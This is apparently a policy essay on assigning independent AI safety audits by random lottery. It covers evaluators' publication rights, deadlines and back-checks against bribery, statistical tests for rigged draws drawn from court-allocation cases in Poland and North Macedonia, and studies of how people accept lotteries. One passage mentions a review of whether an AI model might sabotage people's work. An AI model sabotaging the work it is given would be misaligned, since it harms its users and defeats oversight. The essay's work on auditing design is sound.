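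Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major cuts. But a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the facts a company calls secret are often the ones needed to judge a model's risk. More than 200 researchers had already signed a public letter demanding that evaluators control their findings and have protection from retaliation.

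The terms have since improved for some evaluators. On October 15 Anthropic agreed to let METR publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data and model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may also describe the redactions and say publicly whether it thinks they are justified. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier, such as SecureBio, still need the company's permission to publish, UA.News reports.

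OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo bars OpenAI from requesting a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. But under a condition quoted by thezvi, which could matter a lot in practice, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

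Such differences would undermine a random assignment of evaluators. If D draws a team it trusts, the public gets a full report, but if D draws a team it doesn't know, it can block publication. Every slot should therefore include the right to publish, on the same terms for every team.

Someone outside the developer also needs to see what it has redacted. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage people's work, Anthropic showed METR the unredacted text, and METR assessed the redactions against four criteria (METR, 2026). A public regime could give that job to a second evaluator that had no part in the audit. This would take some of the evaluator's time, but much less than a full slot.

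### Safeguards and their costs

**Deadlines** stop a developer or official from delaying an audit until it no longer matters. The rules might give D 10 working days after notice to supply its records, give the evaluators another 20 to finish testing, and require the report to be published within 30 days of its delivery. In Brazil, where senior auditors resigned over delayed reports, a fixed publication date would at least have shown who was late.

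But rigid deadlines can also help a developer that stalls. If the Hugging Face inquiry had ended on schedule, its report would have rested on less than half of the evidence. The testing period should start only once the evaluators confirm that they have the records they asked for, and the rules should count D's late replies as a finding against it. Publication may also need a short delay if criminals could exploit a weakness before D repairs it, but the delay should cover only that finding.

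**A reserve list** provides a replacement when an audit falls through. The organiser uses the original seed to rank all ten developers, audits the top four and treats the fifth as first reserve. If each audit has a 10% chance of falling through, at least one will do so in 34% of rounds and two or more in about 5%, so one reserve is usually enough. However, the reserve must keep accounts, office space and staff ready for an audit that will probably not happen.

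A reserve list can also hide corruption. If an official excuses developer D and picks a replacement from the list, four audits still take place and nobody has to explain an empty slot. An excused developer should therefore be audited in the next round, in addition to the four drawn then. With only five evaluation teams, one postponed audit would use up all the spare capacity. The evaluators also need a reserve, and if the fifth team replaces one that withdraws, it cannot take on a postponed audit.

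**Published reasons** make deferrals harder to sell. The register should record who asked for the delay, who approved it and the new date. Some good reasons are sensitive. For instance, a developer under cyberattack should not have to describe the attack publicly. In such cases, the organiser could publish a general reason within a week and the details after the audit, with a court or other outside body reading the full request in the meantime.

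A report is harder to suppress if it goes to several recipients. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the unredacted text to the developer's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. The evaluator should send all the copies at the same time, so that D cannot negotiate changes before anyone else has read it. Adding an office that answers to the legislature would help if the regulator is corrupt. If three outside recipients each had an independent 50% chance of taking money to keep quiet, the chance of all three doing so would be one in eight.

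Each extra copy is another chance for trade secrets to leak, so three recipients are probably better than ten. The evaluator can also publish a hash of the full report on the day of delivery, so that any later change can be detected. D should still be able to correct factual errors, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, but in dated comments kept on file with the original.

A second draw can select finished audits for back-checks, the independent repeats that Gujarat used to keep its pollution auditors honest. The organiser should hold this draw after the evaluators have delivered their reports, with a fresh public seed, so that no team knows in advance whether another will repeat its work. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that can revoke an evaluator's accreditation. Such a body could run the back-checks, and the draw would stop it from exempting evaluators it favours.

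Back-checks use up audit slots. If one slot in four goes to them, each developer's odds of an audit fall from 40% to 30%. In the example where half of all audits are neutralised, back-checks are worthwhile only if they reduce that share to below a third. Repeating a few important tests instead of the whole audit would use considerably fewer slots.

Back-checks may also be too weak to stop a large bribe. Suppose they cover a quarter of audits and catch half of the sold audits they check. A $10 million bribe would then be deterred only if the evaluator expected to lose more than $80 million if caught, which exceeds the $71 million of new funding that METR announced in 2026. Losing accreditation is unlikely to cost a small nonprofit that much, so the people who take bribes would have to face prison.

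The main model in the Hugging Face attack was already out of reach when the investigators arrived, so the developer should also have to keep a frozen copy of the audited model and its logs until the back-check period ends. This means securing one more copy against theft. The back-check team should take its own random sample of the logs, because it may well repeat the first team's mistake if it relies on the records the developer chose for that team.

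## Testing past assignments for signs of rigging

After several rounds, an AI audit lottery leaves a record of which developers it selected, which teams audited them, when, and what they found. Outsiders can search that record for patterns that an honest draw would rarely produce. Courts have the most experience with such tests, because many assign cases to judges at random and some have faced accusations of cheating. Tests of court assignments have mostly raised suspicions that only documents or insiders could confirm or rule out.

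### Comparing a record with the published odds

Suppose an organiser has held six rounds, each time drawing four of ten developers, A to J, at equal odds. That makes 24 selections, or an average of 2.4 per developer. C and H came up four times each, D, F and J three times, B, E and I twice, G once and A never.

To measure how uneven this record is, a tester subtracts 2.4 from each developer's count, squares the differences and adds them up, which gives 14.4. A computer can then simulate six honest draws 10,000 times and count how many simulated records are at least as uneven. Roughly half will be, because 14.4 is exactly the average for honest draws, so the record as a whole is ordinary even though A's absence looks odd.

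The chi-squared test, a standard test of fit, uses the same differences but replaces the simulation with a formula. The textbook formula assumes selections are independent, but a developer can't fill two slots in the same draw. Records of fair draws are therefore more even than the formula predicts, and the test can miss some rigging. A simulation avoids this problem and can also use different odds for each round if the list or the groups change.

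The same method works for connections between developers and evaluators. A tester might list the developers that share investors or former staff with an evaluator, then check whether they get that evaluator unusually often, receive later visits or get milder reports. Ferraz and Finan made a similar check in Brazil by comparing reports on mayors from different parties.

The tester should decide which pattern to test for before looking at the record. If draws from five eligible teams are fair, a developer that has had two audits has a 4% chance of drawing one particular team both times, but a 20% chance of drawing the same team twice, whichever team that is. Someone who searches the records of ten such developers for a repeat will therefore probably find one, even if no draw was rigged.

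### Poland: 56 cases out of 100

Since January 2018, a computer system run by Poland's justice ministry has assigned court cases to judges. A Warsaw court released one judge from 100 cases after she moved to another division, and the system redistributed them in a new draw among 17 judges. Aneta Łazarska received 56 of the cases, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sprawa sędzi Anety Łazarskiej i sądowego totolotka pod lupą Trybunału Sprawiedliwości UE*.

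If all 17 had equal odds, each would get about six cases on average. The chance that any of them would get 56 or more is below 1 in 10⁴⁰.

However, the rules do not give judges equal odds. The ministry's description of the procedure, which appears in Informatyk Zakładowy's *Algorytm losowania utworzony na podstawie dokumentacji analitycznej* (2021), says that the system first forms a pool of the judges with the lowest "cost" for the case, a measure that reflects their workload, and then draws only from that pool. Suppose, for illustration, that the pool holds two judges and Łazarska's recorded workload stays low enough to keep her in it for all 100 draws. She would then expect 50 cases, and would get 56 or more about 14% of the time. The real explanation may be different, and could still be an error or manipulation. To find out, a tester needs the pool and the recorded workloads for each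 draw.

The Moje Państwo Foundation spent four years in dispute with the ministry over access to the algorithm before the Supreme Administrative Court ruled in 2021 that it was public information. The foundation's *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (2021) reports that the ministry then published 46 pages of text and diagrams. Jan Żankowski, an engineer who reviewed them for the foundation, said they were good enough to write a working copy of the program. But he warned that the ministry might run a modified version, or repeat a draw until it got the result it wanted. He also asked who controlled a setting labelled "Exclude from the draw".

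Poland's state auditor had found more basic problems. It concluded that missing functions had prevented the project from achieving random and even allocation by the end of the audit, as quoted in Joanna Mazur's *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as Public Information*.

In a separate dispute over the source code, a Warsaw court ruled that the code was not public information and that professional bodies, not society, should check official software, according to Watchdog Polska's *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm*. The Supreme Administrative Court took up the question in 2022, but Open Data Kosovo (2023) found that the ministry was still resisting release in 2023.

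Outsiders can now see much more about individual draws. Dariusz Mazur (2025), a deputy justice minister, told parliament that anyone can look up a draw's report by case number, and that the ministry has published the reports in bulk since October 2024. According to an official guide on gov.pl, a full report shows the judges in the pool, their positions and workloads, the random number, and the calculation that used it to select a judge. Anyone can repeat that calculation, but the random number comes from the system's own generator, so a correct report does not prove that the ministry ran the draw only once.

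These reports helped to address a suspicion that no statistical test could have settled, because a single draw provides almost no data. In February 2025 the court in Warsaw drew a judge for a politically sensitive case about the misuse of a justice ministry fund, and a rumour spread that only one judge had been in the draw. Three days later the court denied this and published the report. Mazur thinks the rumour began with a second report, for the draw of lay judges. The list of participants settles the question directly, provided that the exclusions were legitimate.

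Court staff still control some of the inputs, and Mazur (2025) said in a later reply to parliament that operators would always have to set some of the system's parameters. The reply also listed nine faults found since December 2023. One occasionally let the system redraw a case whose category had since been closed. Another wrongly left out absent judges when the system divided up a colleague's cases. Mazur described the recent faults as minor but said that those in the system's first year had seriously affected assignments.

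The people most affected by a draw also have incomplete access to its data. A defendant asked for the workloads, the pool and the names of the operators behind the choice of judge in his appeal. In *II SAB/Lu 183/25* (2026), the Wojewódzki Sąd Administracyjny w Lublinie, a regional administrative court, agreed that draw data are public in principle. But it held that he could not use a public information request to pursue his own case, and told him to consult the court file instead.

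Łazarska took her doubts to the EU's Court of Justice. Its adviser, Advocate General Dean Spielmann, thought that publishing the algorithm and the draw reports made the system transparent enough without the source code, according to TVN24's *Sprawa odsunięcia sędzi. Opinia rzecznika TSUE*. He also said that a check should be possible if a party asks for one or serious doubts arise. On October 15, 2026, the court ruled that a panel formed by such a redraw still counts as an independent tribunal, even if the judge cannot contest the assignment (Rzeczpospolita, *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny*, 2026). The ruling settles the panel's legal status but does not explain the 56 cases.

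300Polityka's *SLPS was called a "ziobrolotek" by judges and caused chaos* (2025) reports a much more serious allegation by Poland's current justice minister, Waldemar Żurek. Citing IT specialists, he said one person in the ministry had been able to decide who got which case. If this is true, access logs or a witness would be far better evidence of it than an uneven distribution of cases.

Żurek's own reform has made the record less useful for testing. In three-judge cases, the system now only has to draw the lead judge. Brussels Signal's *Polish Government ends random selection of judges for court cases* (2025) objects that court chairmen chosen by the ministry can pick the other two. The ministry replies on gov.pl that chairmen must follow open rules, such as taking judges in alphabetical order. Outsiders can easily check whether chairmen followed alphabetical order, but they can no longer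 test two of the three seats for randomness.

### Orders to the clerks in Skopje

In a better-documented case from North Macedonia, a justice ministry inspection found that Skopje's criminal court had assigned cases by hand instead of using the automatic module of its case-management system, Meta.mk reports. The court had also changed its annual plan ten times in two years.

Prosecutors charged the court's former president, Vladimir Panchevski, with telling clerks in 2016, orally and in initialled orders, which judges should get certain cases (Meta.mk). The wider accusation covered at least 40 cases between 2013 and 2016, most brought by the prosecution office for organised crime and corruption. A court sentenced him to three and a half years in prison (Meta.mk), but the Supreme Court overturned the verdict in February 2022 and ordered a retrial (MIA, *Criminal Court ex-president Vladimir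 Panchevski to be released from prison*, 2022). His guilt was unproven at that point, but the inspectors' finding that the court had bypassed the module did not depend on the verdict.

Statistics might have shown that some judges received too many corruption cases, but not that the clerks had skipped the draw or who had told them to. To establish that, investigators needed the system's records, the written orders and the clerks themselves. The Ministry of Justice has since carried out another inspection of the courts, for 2024, and found no manual allocation, according to its *Minutes of the Commission for Supervision of AKMIS in Courts Published*.

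Written instructions also feature in a dispute at Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, which is separate from the courts that use the computer system. Judge Anna Korwin-Piotrowska displayed yellow notes containing what she said were instructions to staff on which judges to choose or avoid, according to Interia's *Korwin-Piotrowska pokazuje żółte karteczki. "Tak manipulowano składami"*. She also said that every case about compulsory vaccination had gone to the same panel. A tester could spot that pattern in the record, but the notes, if genuine, show that somebody intended it. Korwin-Piotrowska was then fighting the tribunal's president over its leadership, so her account needs independent confirmation.

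### Uneven is not the same as rigged

Conversely, assignments can depart from randomness for innocent reasons, as American appeals courts show. *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals* (Levy and Chilton, 2015) questioned the common assumption that these courts form their three-judge panels at random. Levy and Chilton collected panels from all twelve regional circuits over five years, according to Mondaq's *How are appellate panels selected*.

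Levy then interviewed 35 judges and senior administrators in five circuits. According to *Are panels really random?* (Southern California Appellate News, 2017), she concluded that strictly random selection was a "myth" and often impractical. In *Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, Levy argues that there can be valid reasons to depart from randomness. Courts may want to spread out a judge's sittings, vary who sits together, or return a case to the panel that heard it before.

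Some departures were deliberate attempts to influence rulings. Wiggin and Dana's *How fair are appellate panel selections* reports that in the 1960s Elbert Tuttle, chief judge of the Fifth Circuit, arranged panels so that each had at least two liberal judges, to make sure that the courts carried out desegregation. A statistical test alone cannot distinguish deliberate steering from an administrator balancing calendars. Testers of an AI lottery can allow for innocent scheduling rules by including them in the simulation, if the organiser published them before the draw.

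### How little six rounds prove

Courts have many cases to test for signs of rigging. If 1,000 cases are split among 17 judges with equal odds, each judge can expect about 59, and the chance that a particular judge gets 100 or more is below one in a million. An AI lottery with two draws a year will have completed six rounds after three years and made only 24 selections.

If each developer has a 0.4 chance of selection in each draw, the probability that a given developer goes unselected in six honest draws is 0.6⁶ = 0.047. That is just below the usual 5% threshold, so a tester who had suspected A in advance might call the result significant. But the streak could have happened to any of the ten developers. In six honest draws, the expected number of developers who are never selected is 10 × 0.047 = 0.47, and the chance of at least one is about 41%.

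A record of rigged draws can look normal. The table compares an honest draw with one that a corrupt organiser secretly repeats once if the first result is A, which cuts A's chance of selection to 16%.

| Rounds | Years | Honest draw never selects A | Honest draw never selects at least one of the ten | Rigged draw never selects A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 13% | 83% | 50% |
| 6 | 3 | 4.7% | 41% | 35% |
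| 8 | 4 | 1.7% | 16% | 25% |
| 11 | 5.5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 15% |

A tester with no particular suspect would need eleven rounds before a complete escape was unusual enough to pass the 5% threshold. By then even the rigged draw would probably have selected A at least once, so the tester would see no complete escape.

Counting all of A's selections works better, but it is still slow. Over 24 rounds, an honest draw would select A about ten times. A tester who alleged rigging whenever A was selected five times or fewer would wrongly accuse an honest organiser 4% of the time and catch the rigged draw 83% of the time. But 24 rounds take twelve years, and few lists of leading AI developers would stay the same that long.

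When a draw is recomputed from its published list, rule and seed, a single wrong name is enough to show, on the same day, that the organiser did not follow the draw. With so few developers, making every draw easy to recompute is far more useful than running a sophisticated test on the record years later.

### What later tests can still catch

Recomputing a draw doesn't test whether the seed was rigged. If someone has bribed a lottery official to steer the numbers, every recomputation will match, and A's suspiciously good luck may be the only public sign of the fraud. A long record can also reveal that officials keep excluding the same strict team or postponing audits of the same developer.

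It is also useful to test the audit results. Because the draw assigns the teams, a lenient team can't easily claim that it attracted safer clients. Over six rounds, each of five teams would carry out about five audits. If a competent team finds a serious fault in half of its audits, the chance that a particular team finds none in five is about 3%. The chance that at least one of the five teams does so is about 15%, so such a record wouldn't justify withdrawing a team's accreditation, but it would justify a back-check and a look at the team's drafts and correspondence.

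Regimes in different countries that use the same evaluators could pool their records to give testers more audits to compare. Each regime should publish its planned tests in advance and keep the records of each audit for several years. Clerks and evaluators also need a safe way to report an improper order to someone outside the organisation, because one initialled note recording such an order could be stronger evidence of rigging than the results of ten years of draws.

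## What makes the affected parties accept a random draw

People don't always judge correctly whether a draw is honest. Viewers of the Pennsylvania lottery in 1980 saw nothing wrong with a draw that insiders had fixed. In Warsaw in 2025, a rumour spread that only one judge had been in a draw, until the court published the report that disproved it. An organiser of AI audits therefore has to run a sound draw and give people good reasons to believe it is sound. Developers that distrust the draw may sue, stall or, if the scheme is voluntary, leave.

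Most of the evidence on whether people accept random draws comes from individuals competing for something they want, such as money, research grants or hospital treatment. An audit is a burden on a company, so the losers of an audit draw are the developers it selects.

### Accepting equal chances but not the coin

People often accept an unequal result if a fair lottery produced it. *Fair Procedures* (Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels, 2005) studied this with games played for money. In one game, both players gain from agreeing, but each prefers a different agreement. One player proposes and the other accepts or rejects. The working-paper version reports similar patterns of acceptance and rejection whether the even-handed option was an equal allocation or an unbiased lottery. It also reports that players readily accepted a lopsided outcome only if the lottery was unbiased.

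Risk may justify grouped odds that give developers A, B and C a two-in-three chance of an audit, but A could see this as a biased lottery. The games do not show whether people accept unequal odds when given a good reason.

Acceptance also falls as the stakes rise. *Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) reports ten experiments with students in the Netherlands. In the first, a car crash has left a young man and an old woman in need of the only free intensive-care bed. The man caused the crash, but he has more years left to live. In one group, 59% judged the arguments for saving each equally strong, but in another group, which had to choose what to do, only 17% would toss a coin. The gap was almost as wide when the questions were about fairness, with 76% judging the arguments equally fair but only 36% judging a coin toss the fairest choice. When the decision was whether two friends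 should go to a play or a concert, 52% accepted a coin toss.

Other studies of grave decisions found similar reluctance. In *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, people decided which of two patients should get a ventilator and could leave the choice to chance. They left it to chance in 20% of the pairs, although 62% of them did so at least once. Keren and Teigen also cite a Swiss survey about where to put nuclear waste, in which only 26% found a lottery acceptable. That survey is closer to an audit draw than most of the evidence because nuclear waste, like an audit, is usually unwanted.

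People seem to object partly to the coin itself. In another version of the hospital story, 30% of students would "toss a coin", 67% would "use a random device" and 78% would give both patients "an equal chance". Yet when students ranked four random methods by fairness, more of them put the coin first than any other method.

People were also more willing to accept a coin toss when the story gave a reason for using one. Acceptance rose from 23% to 40% when a doctor in the story asked whether anyone had a better option, and to 48% when the other two doctors were deadlocked. In a story about a kidney transplant, the average rating of a coin toss rose from 3.7 to 5.5 out of 10 when the doctor was a distant relative of one patient.

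An organiser of AI audits could give the same reason, but a government would find it awkward to say publicly that its own officials might favour a company. Talking about "equal chances" is easier, but if the organiser avoids mentioning dice and lottery balls, people will be surprised on the day of the draw.

Some people who oppose a lottery accept it after thinking about the alternatives. *What are the views of Quebec and Ontario citizens on the tiebreaker*, a study of how to allocate critical care in a pandemic, quotes participants who first opposed a lottery and later thought it the fairest way to break a tie. Most of those who accepted it still wanted it only as a last resort.

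### Who performs the draw, and how

Two procedures with identical odds can seem unequally fair. Eliaz and Rubinstein, in *On the Fairness of Random Procedures*, asked 677 students from 58 countries to compare six pairs of such procedures. All had taken or were taking a course in game theory, so they were better prepared than most people to see that the odds were the same. Three of the pairs bear on an audit draw:

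- **Choosing an exam date.** A class can pick one student at random to decide, or have everyone hand in a choice and draw one of the notes. The second method seemed fairer to 52% and the first to 5%.
- **Firing one worker who failed a test.** An employer can read the results in random order and fire the first person who failed, or identify everyone who failed and then draw a name. Identifying them first seemed fairer to 40%, and the other method to 6%.
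- **Giving a mother's kidney to one of her twins.** A doctor or the mother can toss the coin. Considering the mother's position, 31% thought it fairer for the doctor to do it and 10% preferred the mother.

The remaining students saw no difference. Their answers give some support to collecting dice rolls from every developer, settling the list before the draw, and keeping people with a stake in the result away from the equipment.

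Who makes the draw matters even if nobody can cheat. *An illusion of unfairness in random coin flips* (2025) reports 11 studies in which 5,925 people competed by physical or virtual coin flip to win a good outcome or avoid a bad one. Losers thought the process less fair, and liked their opponent less, when the opponent had flipped the coin. They partly believed that the flipper could influence the result. This impression formed quickly and was hard to correct, so a mathematical proof of fairness may not satisfy a developer whose rival supplied the final number. It is better to take the final numbers from a national lottery that no developer runs.

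There is little evidence on whether people trust physical draws more than computer draws. The most direct comparison comes from *RCTs, Awareness, and Assignment Effects* (Hnilo, 2026), which reports a field experiment with a soil-testing programme for farmers in India. Some villages used a public lottery to choose the recipients, and others used a computer in private. In both, organisers read out the names of those selected and those left out. The farmers got no test results for a month, so Hnilo could see how they reacted to the selection alone.

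In Hnilo's experiment, farmers who lost a public lottery changed how they farmed and managed money, compared with farmers in villages that never heard of the programme. In agriculture, farmers whom a computer had not selected behaved much like those in the comparison villages. Selected farmers behaved the same way under either method. Hnilo measured behaviour more than trust, but the experiment suggests that losers react more strongly to a public lottery than to a computer's private selection, even when organisers announce both results in public. A post on the World Bank's *Development Impact* blog makes the related argument that a ceremony makes winners and losers more visible and may cause resentment.

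Organisers sometimes choose a public draw because relations are already tense. In a refugee settlement in Uganda, the charity GiveDirectly and its evaluator, IDinsight, planned a public lottery to set the order in which 10,000 households would join a cash programme. They hoped a fair and transparent process would avoid inflaming conflicts between groups.

### When the person deciding can play favourites

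Schmidt and Trautmann (2019), in *Implementing (Un)fair Procedures?*, studied people who could cheat. Their 876 participants worked in groups of three, in which one person decided which of the other two got €8 and which got €2. The decider had no good reason to prefer either recipient, but could see both recipients' political views. When one recipient's views were closer to the decider's own, the decider gave that person the €8 in 25 of 28 cases.

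Letting everyone see the political views did not help. Deciders then showed favouritism in 30 of 32 cases, and recipients expected it. But when deciders could publicly hand the choice to a fifty-fifty random device at no cost, most of them did, and some still did when it cost them money. In another version, deciders secretly set the odds of a lottery, and even odds were their most common choice.

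The recipients could spend a little of their money to raise or cut the decider's pay. Deciders expected the recipient of €2 to cut their pay by €0.83 on average when they had made the choice themselves, but expected a gain of €0.11 when a random device had made it. An official who has to tell a powerful company that it faces an audit may likewise be glad to say that a draw made the choice.

These results are encouraging about people with a mild bias, but nobody had bribed the deciders. An official who has taken money to spare A will not volunteer for a fair lottery. The failure of transparency is more worrying for AI, because several current arrangements rely on publicity to keep choices honest.

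A check that people can make themselves should work better than general openness. *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions* separates two doubts an applicant may have, whether the school system worked out her place correctly and whether it used the promised procedure at all. Publishing the lowest score that won a place at each school deals with the first doubt, because she can compare it with her own score. Dealing with the second also requires a "predictable" multi-stage procedure that applicants learn from as they take part. With both the published scores and such a procedure, according to Hakimov, a corrupt designer can't switch procedures or give false information without students noticing. A laboratory experiment supported these remedies.

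An audit draw could publish a similar cutoff. If each developer gets a number between 0 and 1 and the four lowest are audited, the organiser might announce that the cutoff was 0.38. A developer with 0.52 can see immediately that it will not be audited. The cutoff makes the result easy to understand, but somebody still has to recompute the numbers from the seed to check them. Until then, a developer has only the organiser's word for its number, unlike a student, who knows her exam score from elsewhere.

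### What people say after a real lottery

Research grant applicants are the best-studied group subject to real lotteries. Fairness is the main reason funders give for using lotteries, according to *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, but applicants are less sure that lotteries are fair.

New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for its small "Explorer" grants since 2013. A panel first rejects weak applications, then a spreadsheet gives the rest random numbers. Liu, Choy and colleagues surveyed 325 applicants, of whom 126 replied (*The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, 2020). Of those who replied, 63% found the lottery acceptable and 25% found it unacceptable. Only 40% would accept one for other types of grant.

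The answers depended heavily on how the applicants had done:

| Applicant's result | Found the lottery acceptable |
|---|---|
| Won the lottery | 18 of 23 (78%) |
| Lost the lottery | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Rejected by the panel before the lottery | 21 of 48 (44%) |
| Did not yet know the result | 37 of 50 (74%) |

Five lottery losers are too few to support conclusions about losers in general. The clearest gap is between winners and people who never reached the draw, who may simply have disliked the panel's decision. Winners were also much more likely to reply to the survey. The 50 people still waiting are probably the best guide to what people think of a draw before their own result can influence their opinion.

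*Benefits by Luck* (Bueno, Nunes and Zucco, 2024) studied lotteries for new public housing in Brazil. According to PoliSciData's *Most Brazilians Don't Back Lotteries to Allocate Public Housing*, winners supported the method more than losers did, but neither applicants nor the general public supported it strongly. Applicants often complained that a lottery does not identify the people who most deserve a home.

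Self-interest can even change what people think the procedure was. In *I win it’s fair, you win it’s not*, Kandul and Nikolaychuk (2023) gave one participant the power to divide some money. They chose that participant at random, though the choice appeared to depend on what the players did. Whether the players considered the choice legitimate depended partly on who had won.

Screening first seems to make a lottery more acceptable. Several New Zealand applicants supported a lottery only if everyone in the draw was of similar merit, and ten wanted outstanding proposals funded without a draw. A German funder instead held the lottery before review. In 2024 it drew 500 applicants from 6,033 short proposals and let them submit full proposals for review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) found that 49.6% of applicants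 preferred this system and 47.8% preferred ordinary review. About 84% thought it better for their workload, but only 35% thought it fairer. The New Zealand and German surveys asked different questions, so the difference in their results may not be due to the order of the steps.

Candidates who pass screening can still differ. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that drawing among everyone above a threshold can fund a weaker proposal and reject a clearly stronger one. An audit draw can similarly pick the safer of two developers. Swiss funding panels avoided much of this problem by using random selection only for close calls, in 8 of 134 applications. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* reports that reluctant panel members grew more accepting of random selection.

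A small trial at the University of Leeds received 26 applications and drew one winner from six middling ones. *Sceptics and champions* (Davies and Ingram, 2025) reports that participants still worried about fairness and quality, and recommends showing people how much luck already affects ordinary review. An AI regulator could do something similar by publishing how developers and evaluators have been choosing one another.

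Lotteries do not seem to deter applicants. After the British Academy began drawing lots among proposals that passed a quality check, applications rose from about 600 to over 1,100 a round, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Its chief executive, Hetan Shah, told Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) that losers find it easier to face their departments because they can say they passed the quality check and were unlucky. His evidence is anecdotal, but a developer might also like to tell its customers that it was chosen by chance.

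### What each party in an AI draw needs to see

None of these studies asked AI developers, evaluators or governments what they would accept. Their interests suggest some answers.

Developers need to see that rivals face the same access rules, that evaluators will protect their secrets, and that selection does not imply guilt. If all companies have equal odds, a selected company can truthfully say it was unlucky, but if the odds depend on risk, customers may reasonably ask why it was in the high-risk group. The public has good reason to want the riskiest developers audited more often, so an organiser can't fully satisfy both groups.

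A developer may also want its selection kept secret until the audit ends, which would prevent outsiders from fully checking the draw before then.

**Evaluators** want steady work. If jobs are assigned by lot and evaluators can see the published record of assignments and exclusions, they know a harsh report can't lose them their next job. But if one of five teams is randomly left out each round, a team has a 59% chance of missing at least one of four rounds and an 18% chance of missing two or more. A small nonprofit can't lay off its researchers for six months and then rehire them, so the organiser should pay the idle team to act as the reserve. Evaluators would also like to return to companies they know, but rivals and sceptics may distrust these repeat assignments.

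**Governments** need a draw that no other government can control. Each should be able to check the draw by running its own program on the published inputs. If the seed combines two national lotteries, a government that can rig the second has an advantage because it already knows the result of the first. Holding both lotteries at the same moment would prevent this. So would sealing each government's dice rolls in a shared box beforehand and opening it only after both lotteries.

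Governments may also disagree about what equal treatment means. Suppose six of the ten developers are American and four are Chinese. An equal draw of four gives every company a 40% chance, but 7% of the time it selects only American companies. Reserving two slots for each country prevents that result but gives each Chinese developer a 50% chance and each American one a 33% chance. Negotiators have to choose between treating countries equally and treating companies equally before the draw, since either side could call the other rule biased afterwards.

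**The public** cannot check a hash function, so most people will rely on somebody who can. They will find the result more convincing if a newspaper, a consumer group and a rival developer all get it than if three government offices do. But people may care more about which companies are audited than about how the draw was run. If the draw passes over a company that has just had a serious accident, explaining that the seed was random will not reassure many of them. Guaranteeing audits of the most dangerous developers would probably do more for public trust than improving the draw procedure.

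### Conditions for trust

The evidence supports some conditions for trust better than others. Even the tested ones come from settings unlike AI audits.

| Condition | What it could mean for an AI draw | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed odds | Developers can contest the odds before the draw | Games support unbiased lotteries; nobody tested odds based on risk |
| A pre-screened list | The most dangerous developers get a guaranteed audit, and the draw covers similar ones | Applicants' comments and answers to questionnaires |
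| A stated reason for using chance | The organiser explains that slots are scarce and officials may be partial | Tested with invented stories |
| A check | Published numbers and a cutoff, with outside programs | Personal checks tested in the laboratory; delegated checks only argued |
| A route of complaint | A body outside the organiser's control hears objections | Only argued |
| Equal treatment over time | No developer bears a much larger share for long | Only argued |

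A complaints body needs narrow powers, or developers could use it to escape audits. Before the draw, it could correct the group a developer was placed in or remove an evaluator with a conflict of interest. Afterwards, it could order the organiser to repeat the calculation with the same seed, but never to hold a new draw. An audit should normally continue while the body considers a complaint, because otherwise every selected developer would have a reason to complain. Publishing the body's decisions would show whether one company's objections succeed unusually often.

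Repeated draws raise a harder problem. *Using a lottery to resolve indeterminacy when allocating resources for drugs* argues that patients who lose one lottery for treatment should be able to enter the next. But if more patients join, the chances of those still waiting get worse, whereas a queue would eventually reach them. In audit draws, the problem is instead that the same developer may keep being selected. With four slots and ten developers at equal odds, there is a 54% chance that at least one developer will be selected in all of the first three draws. That developer is likely to suspect that the draws were rigged, even if they were fair.

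Reserving only one slot in each later round for the four developers audited last time reduces this chance to 25% but weakens deterrence. The Ugandan approach, which draws the order of visits at random and eventually reaches everyone, would spread the burden even more evenly, but AI developers could then predict their audits much as they could under a fixed rotation.
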